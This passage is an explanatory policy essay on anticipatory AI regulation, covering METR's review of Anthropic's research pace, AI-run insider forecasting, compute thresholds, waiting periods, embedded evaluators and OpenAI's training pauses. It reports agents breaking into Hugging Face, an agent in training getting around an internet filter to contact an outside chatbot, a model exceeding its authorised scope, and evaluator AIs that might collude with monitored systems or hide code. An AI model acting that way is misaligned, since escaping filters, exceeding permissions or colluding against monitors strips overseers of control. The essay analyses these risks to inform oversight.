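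In its review of 5 November, METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed what it calls an early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra compared METR's broader assessment with the wording of the policy and concluded that Anthropic now appeared to be past the threshold.

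On 10 November Anthropic amended its prospectus again, saying it now considered the threshold met. It based this on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on anything it had seen current models do. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card assesses one model and the prospectus covers future research.

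A trigger gives advance notice only if it is worded in terms of what the developer expects, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic did not state which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and Zinner found no announcement apart from the filing. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. Anthropic could partly solve this problem by giving its forecast to METR, which could publish a score for it once the models existed.

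Outside reviewers have had very different amounts of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the November review, METR also had data from its eleven weeks of work on Anthropic's pace.

### Why the baseline and the interval matter so much

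Two years' worth of progress takes 12.2 months at 1.97 times the baseline and 12 months at exactly twice the baseline. A dispute over whether the July models had crossed the threshold may therefore be about a difference of less than a week.

METR's later estimate of 1.9, based on the scores of Anthropic's models, has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Read as a rough probability distribution, that interval implies about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. This is not strong proof either way, so if strong proof is required, the conclusion depends on whether it must show that Anthropic has reached a doubling or that it has not. Under the decision rule, a 40% chance already justifies any measure that costs less than 40% of the loss it would prevent.

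The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the statistics can. Mowshowitz reports that METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra describes the baseline as the previous twelve months. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 12 points a year in the first seven months of METR's baseline and 17 points a year in the last twelve. The recent pace of 29 points a year is 1.9 times the average of about 15, but 1.7 times the pace of the faster stretch. Under the policy, the faster stretch would be the baseline if it covered at least three model generations.

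The condition on the fastest earlier rate does not specify whether Anthropic must beat only its own record or other companies' as well, and this also affects the result. Epoch AI found that across the industry, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others, before AI was contributing much to research. When METR added other companies' models to its calculation, the acceleration fell to 1.4.

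The conditions on causes are easier to meet. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October, which is more than "plausible" requires. On whether the trend would continue, METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express. Cotra's reading is therefore strongest on the cause of the acceleration and weakest on its size, where a different baseline could reverse the conclusion.

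An earlier warning on pace would be even harder to measure. If the acceleration rose by 0.1 a month, a safeguard that took six months would have to start at 1.4 to be ready at 2.0. With an interval as wide in proportion as METR's, the true value behind a measured 1.4 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.1. Anthropic could still use 1.4 to start easy measures, such as extra logging, and keep the more demanding ones for stronger evidence. In November, McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat. Setting the baseline period in that report, before the next measurement, would prevent much of this argument from recurring.

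### Automated forecasts from inside the companies

The economist Jason Abaluck wants regulators to use the forecast itself as the trigger. Most existing proposals tie safeguards to capabilities that a model already has. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) objects that these capabilities may be poor proxies for danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change in something nobody measured.

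In his scheme, a public or independent agency runs several AI systems as evaluators. They can read but not alter the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer. Each independently estimates the probability of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer continues as planned. When the probability passes a set level, the regulator steps in, most naturally by pausing development while people do a thorough audit. Development resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period.

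The questions have to be as exact as a betting contract. In one example, the evaluators suppose that OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 to the public before June 2028 without certain biological safeguards. They then estimate the chance that, by June 2029, an incident in which the model played a substantial part will have killed at least a million people.

A dashboard like this would work well with the trigger calculation. A regulator that needs six months to put a safeguard in place and checks every three months would watch the probability nine months ahead. The inside view could also cover developments missing from public scores, such as the unreleased models behind Anthropic's acceleration.

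Abaluck admits that nobody has shown that AI can forecast catastrophes. By his analysis, the best models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than proven superforecasters. He would first test whether inside access helps forecast things that happen often, such as release dates, the scores of unreleased models and small security failures. One possible test is how much a model can speed up the training of another. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small neural network about 52-fold, compared with about 4-fold for a skilled person.

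Success on such questions would be encouraging but might not carry over to disasters. If an evaluator gave each of 100 possible disasters a 1% chance, about one should happen. If the true chance were 2%, about two should happen, and one such record would be too little evidence to tell which chance was right. A forecast of what will happen "if the developer carries on" also can't be scored when it leads the developer to pause, because its condition is never met.

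The evaluators might also be deceived, or cooperate with the systems they are meant to watch. Abaluck would use evaluator models from several sources, keep their identities secret from developers, and punish deliberate concealment with fines, loss of permission to train, or criminal charges. To protect trade secrets, he would run the evaluators on machines with no outside connection and release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. He accepts that it may be impossible to ensure that a capable model never hides code.

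He leaves the level of the trigger mostly open. He writes that a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would call for immediate action, but that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown. His forecasts alone can't set the number, because they give the chance of disaster if development continues, while L in the decision rule depends on how much of that risk a pause would remove. If a one-year pause did 1% as much harm as extinction and removed the whole risk, a 1% chance would be enough to justify it. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the chance would have to be 10%. If it only postponed the same danger by a year, almost no probability would be high enough to justify it.

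## Laws, waiting periods and slowdowns that act before deployment

Abaluck's scheme needs a regulator with the legal power to pause a developer, and lawmakers can take years to create one. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but didn't gain the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, until August 2026. The table lists the main steps alongside the best AI models of the time, with METR's 50% time horizons where they exist.

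| Date | Step in EU law | The frontier |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 (ChatGPT is 19 months away) |
| December 2023 | Lawmakers agree on the main points | GPT-4, 3.5 minutes |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI's first reasoning model is a month away |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5, 3.6 hours |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours |

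Between the agreement of December 2023 and the start of enforcement, the best time horizon grew at least 270-fold. But the slow process gave lawmakers time during the negotiations to add duties for general-purpose models, which were missing from the Commission's original draft. If they had passed that draft within a year, the Act would have left out the systems that now worry people most.

### Duties based on training compute

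The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training text. By this estimate, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

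The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so they often know before training ends that a model will cross it. The notice is therefore one of the few legal duties that can apply to a system still in development. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

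The threshold works only if training compute is a good guide to what a model can do, and letting models think longer has weakened that link. Alibaba trained its small open model Qwen3-4B on about 36 trillion text fragments. By the same formula, this took about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Yet in Goemans and colleagues' example, the model matched OpenAI's o3-mini. Alibaba would not have to notify the Commission on the basis of compute, however long users let the model think.

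Regulators can't easily fix this by counting the computing power a model uses to answer, because nobody knows before release how much each user will use. The Commission can also designate a model as risky on other grounds, such as its test scores or number of users, but those generally require a finished model, so the Commission would have to rely on audits again.

### California, New York and Illinois

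California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from current and future models. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. These summaries can cover unreleased models, but developers don't have to wait for the state's approval.

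New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Only the plans address risks in advance, since incidents are reported after a system has gone wrong.

An Illinois law in force since 1 January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, and requires employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions about them. The law covers present use but will still apply when employers switch to better models. It doesn't require a compute threshold or a forecast, but it can't prevent a harm that begins inside an AI company.

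Published plans and reports are only as good as companies choose to make them. Mowshowitz doubts that a legislature could write risk report requirements that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its own separate policy.

### Acting early or waiting to legislate

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) uses finance theory to argue that legislators gain something by not passing AI bills yet. In finance, the right to decide later is called an option, and it is valuable when the decision is hard to reverse and more information is coming.

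Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and has a 40% chance of working, in which case it prevents $3 billion of harm a year. If legislators pass it now and it stays in force for ten years, the expected gain is $2 billion. If they wait a year, learn whether it works, and pass it for the remaining nine years only if it does, the expected gain is $7.2 billion. Waiting is much better, even though passing the rule now is better than never passing it.

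But if legislators can repeal the rule after a year, passing it now yields $7.4 billion, slightly more than waiting. The value of waiting came from the difficulty of repeal. (This assumes they would learn as much either way. In practice they may learn more by trying the rule, or may find it politically impossible to repeal.)

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends revisable rules of this kind. He thinks research alone could take decades to produce mature methods for managing AI risk, so companies should adopt rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with their products. On this view, critics should worry less about rigour and ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it lists. This approach suits voluntary commitments better than statutes, but a company can also use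 a revision to weaken a commitment, as Anthropic's critics say it did in February 2026.

Legislators could also pass a rule now and let it take effect later. On a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier discussed "automatability triggers", which would activate new regulations once AI can do much of the work of complying with them. That would keep the cost of early legislation down. But because the trigger depends on the cost of compliance rather than on danger, a model may become dangerous before the regulations take effect.

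AI won't make every legal duty cheaper to comply with. Lawfare gives the example of a rule that a developer must wait several months before distributing a model's weights. AI can't shorten that wait, however good it gets at paperwork. This is a drawback if the aim is cheap compliance, but it is also why a waiting period is useful against fast progress.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

The employees' letter of July 2026 asked only for the means to slow down. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an actual slowdown. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training.

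He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

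Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He compares studying them to doing human psychology on bacteria. Today's models deceive and cheat, so researchers can use extra time productively, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument for slowing down now rather than earlier, but it could also justify waiting until later, when there will be even more to study, unless models become too dangerous to study before then.

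Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among democratic countries on the rate of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman agreed and promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk called Amodei "right", according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Because legislation takes time, Amodei wanted companies to set standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

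On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail, and the table shows when each would apply.

| Proposal | When it would apply |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | At the start of training, the start of internal use, and release |
| Tests by government agencies or licensed organisations | Before release, with power to block training and internal use too |
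| Embedded evaluators | All the time |
| A waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Before a much more capable model may help to build its successors |
| Capability thresholds | Before training or deployment, if safety has not kept up |

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but he doesn't specify the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. This avoids the problem with Qwen3-4B, but officials can measure capability only once there is something to test, whereas they know before training how much computing power a company plans to use. To block a training run in advance, they would need a forecast of the model's capabilities, or tests on partly trained versions of it.

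### How a waiting period works

A waiting period is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

Anthropic is already trying a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. It can use the model for security and safety research as soon as it approves the model for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait could lengthen over time, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes.

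Suppose model A helps to build model B, and B then helps to build C. Under a waiting period, B can't be used to build C until the wait ends. A 14-day wait therefore allows at most 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. But the wait doesn't limit how much capability each round adds, so a few very large jumps would still be possible.

A waiting period before a company can use a new model in its own research would currently slow that research only a little. Suppose the company trains a new frontier model every 60 days, and each model makes research 10% faster than the last. With a 14-day wait, the company would have to use the older model for about a quarter of the time, which would make its research about 2% slower. With a 60-day wait, it would always be one model behind and about 9% slower, and a 90-day wait would make it about 13% slower. If models began to build much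 better successors within a week or two, the same wait would slow research far more.

The 60 to 90 days in the legal proposal would also leave enough time for a serious outside study. METR spent eleven weeks, or about 77 days, at Anthropic measuring the company's pace. Fourteen days is enough to run standard tests, but probably not to find out how a model behaves over long projects or to investigate something odd.

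If the waiting period applied only to a "much more capable" model, a company could avoid it by making the same gain in several steps, each too small to count. Exempting safety research also creates a loophole, since a better method for catching a model's mistakes may make the next model more capable too. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research, and that the essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of how the company used the model.

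### What a six-week delay buys

Anthropic has also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay is therefore an example of anticipation, since Anthropic was responding to what a model might be able to do before the model existed.

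Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase nearly half of a three-month lead. It is much less substantial as time for safety research, since six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter of the two periods Amodei hoped for in September and less than a quarter of the six months that an ordinary safeguard took in earlier examples. Smaller research projects also continue during the delay, so some of the progress is only stored up for later, as in an overhang.

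The staff changes may matter more than the training delay, because they add to safety work and take away from capability work for as long as people stay in their new jobs. Anthropic has moved dozens of people from capability teams to security, alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend) and monitoring, and is moving well over 100 more, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

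Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic alone also decides when its security is good enough. Both objections are correct, but Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes the company moved something. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before the essay presented it to the public.

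Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and it held back Mythos from February to June 2026. These delays give defenders time but do little to slow AI self-improvement, because the company can still use an unreleased model in its own research. Slowing self-improvement requires delaying training or limiting internal use.

### Embedded evaluators

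If outsiders can't see a company's slowdown, someone inside has to check it. Amodei draws on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Embedded evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. They could read the schedule of a delayed training run, or look up which projects used a new model during its 14 days.

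Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, recommends similar steps for the industry, according to Amodei. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept it. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and they find "employee-like access" expensive and annoying to provide. Consistent with this, Anthropic withheld some information from METR and cut the public report heavily. An evaluator who sees everything but can publish little still helps, because a company is less likely to break a promise when an outsider would know. A law could guarantee the access that METR now gets only with each company's consent.

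### Who would gain and who might keep going

Rules for frontier developers may protect the companies already at the frontier from new competitors. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford government tests and a resident evaluator, while a challenger must pay for them with much less money. Amodei answers that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That would exempt small firms, but not a firm trying to become the fourth or fifth large developer.

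The waiting period could have the opposite effect. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, a follower whose new model merely equalled the leader's could put it to work immediately. The leader would lose up to 60 or 90 days, which is most of a lead of a few months. Whether established companies gain overall therefore depends on how the law combines fixed costs with waiting. (Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, so investors evidently weren't alarmed, but an index company was also adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy.)

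Some rivals are not slowing down. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Amodei wants a law because a voluntary delay by one company may pass the lead to another.

An American law would not bind China. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most. If a 90-day wait slowed American research by 13%, as in the example, and Chinese research did not slow, the lead would shrink by about a month and a half each year. The United States could sustain this for a few years with a twelve-month lead, but not for long with a six-month lead. Amodei would use the time gained through export controls on chips and limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways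 to restrain China, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates.

Others fear the regulator more than the companies. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei explains how to make AI behave but not who would restrain the officials with the power to shut it down. Those officials could block a company for political reasons or demand favours for leaving it alone. Amodei wants clear procedures for any order to stop, but these would restrain officials only if a court could enforce them in time.

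A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October, would have restrained officials far more. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked for a halt, only from a federal judge in Washington, and only by showing an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A law becomes more like a rule based on audits as it demands more certainty before anyone can act. This one would be hard to abuse but nearly useless for anticipation, because officials could rarely prove that a model still in training posed an imminent risk.

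The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, whereas the November essay proposed letting states go further than federal law. After the leak, Anthropic said it would update the language. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, believes Anthropic's lobbying is meant to keep oversight minimal, whatever Amodei's essays propose. Public support for a bill would be better evidence of Anthropic's aims than another essay, but the company has not yet publicly backed a bill containing Amodei's proposed speed limit.

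A federal pacing law also lacks the president's support. CBS News reported in late September that Donald Trump had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He could veto such a law, and the agencies that would enforce it answer to him. This makes the states more important, at least while Congress leaves them free to act.

Some lawmakers think pacing is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar saying that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. Amodei rejects even a pause, partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei holds that belief or how he would discover it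 was wrong. Enforcing a ban would also require forecasting, since officials would have to recognise a superintelligent system before anyone finished building it.

### When OpenAI stopped

People have argued since 2023 about whether an AI company could stop in the middle of a race, and in 2026 OpenAI twice held back some of its training. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

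The second stop was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Soon afterwards it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

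So a leading developer can stop quickly, even at considerable cost, but it is less clear that it can judge when to start again. OpenAI itself decided in each case when the danger had passed. The next escape came only 23 days after the August hold ended, so whatever OpenAI had fixed was not enough. By the end of November it had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it placed at the "High" level for self-improvement, according to Diario TI.

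Both pauses were also reactions to something that had gone wrong. They are good evidence that a company will stop after an embarrassing incident, but weaker evidence that it would stop because of a forecast, when it has nothing to show the public and its rivals are still working. Anthropic's delay is closer to that situation, and it lasted only six weeks.

On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own proposal to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people. In it, OpenAI asks every frontier company to commit to never building superintelligence if that would mean losing control of it. Tech Trenches notes that the proposal has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's idea of using perplexity as a common measure of capability. Perplexity normally means how badly a model predicts text, and is a version of the loss that forecasters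 use. If OpenAI means it in this sense, reinforcement learning will make perplexity as unreliable a measure of skill as it has made the loss.

### Talks with China

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue about advanced AI. The next exchange was due by November. Amodei applauded the channel in a footnote to his second essay.

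A hotline is useful once something has gone wrong, for example if one country's agents attack the other's networks and each government has to decide whether the attack was deliberate, but it doesn't slow AI development. To agree on a slower pace, each side would need a way to check that the other was not secretly training a larger model, such as records of where chips are or inspections of data centres. The employees ask for such tools in their letter. These take years to develop, so there is a case for starting now even if neither government wants to slow down yet.

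For now, the United States is mostly trying to slow only China's AI development. New American rules on remote access to chips led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia, according to Diario TI. Export controls may protect the lead that allows the United States to slow its own development, but they also give China a reason to see any talk of pacing AI as an attempt to hold it back.

### Preparing society instead

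A government that can't slow AI down can still shorten its own response time. Suppose a hospital takes 60 days to install a security fix, and better tools cut this to 10. The hospital gains 50 days for every new flaw, whereas a six-week delay in AI training gives it 42 days once. Anthropic's 18,000 repairs are some evidence that a company with strong AI models can find and fix flaws on a large scale. A hospital usually has to wait for its suppliers, so the biggest gains may come from helping the firms and volunteers who maintain widely used software.

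The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues for steps that would do little harm if the forecast is wrong. It proposes, for example, using AI to rewrite old open-source code in programming languages that prevent common security flaws. The new code would be safer against ordinary criminals even if AI stopped improving.

Biosecurity offers similar opportunities. Suppose a system for detecting new viruses in sewage costs $100 million and would save $80 million by catching ordinary outbreaks earlier. If AI never helps anyone make a virus, the government loses only $20 million. Under the earlier rule, p > C / L, the ordinary benefits reduce the probability of an AI-assisted attack needed to justify the system to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Since forecasters disagree by decades, measures that pass this test even with a sceptic's estimates are the easiest to agree on.

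Public bodies can also prepare by making their rules quicker to change. The European Commission can already adjust the AI Act's compute threshold without a new statute, and Amodei would let an agency extend the waiting period. An agency with that power needs technical staff, regular access to unreleased models and a fixed date for reviewing each rule, so that an outdated threshold doesn't stay in force just because nobody is responsible for it. Le Pogam fears the same discretion that lets the agency keep up with AI, so a legislature might let the agency change thresholds quickly but require a court to approve any order to stop.

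This kind of preparation works best against misuse and accidents that reach the outside world. It helps much less against an AI system that escapes control inside the company that built it, where the available defences are the company's own monitoring, its evaluators and its willingness to stop.
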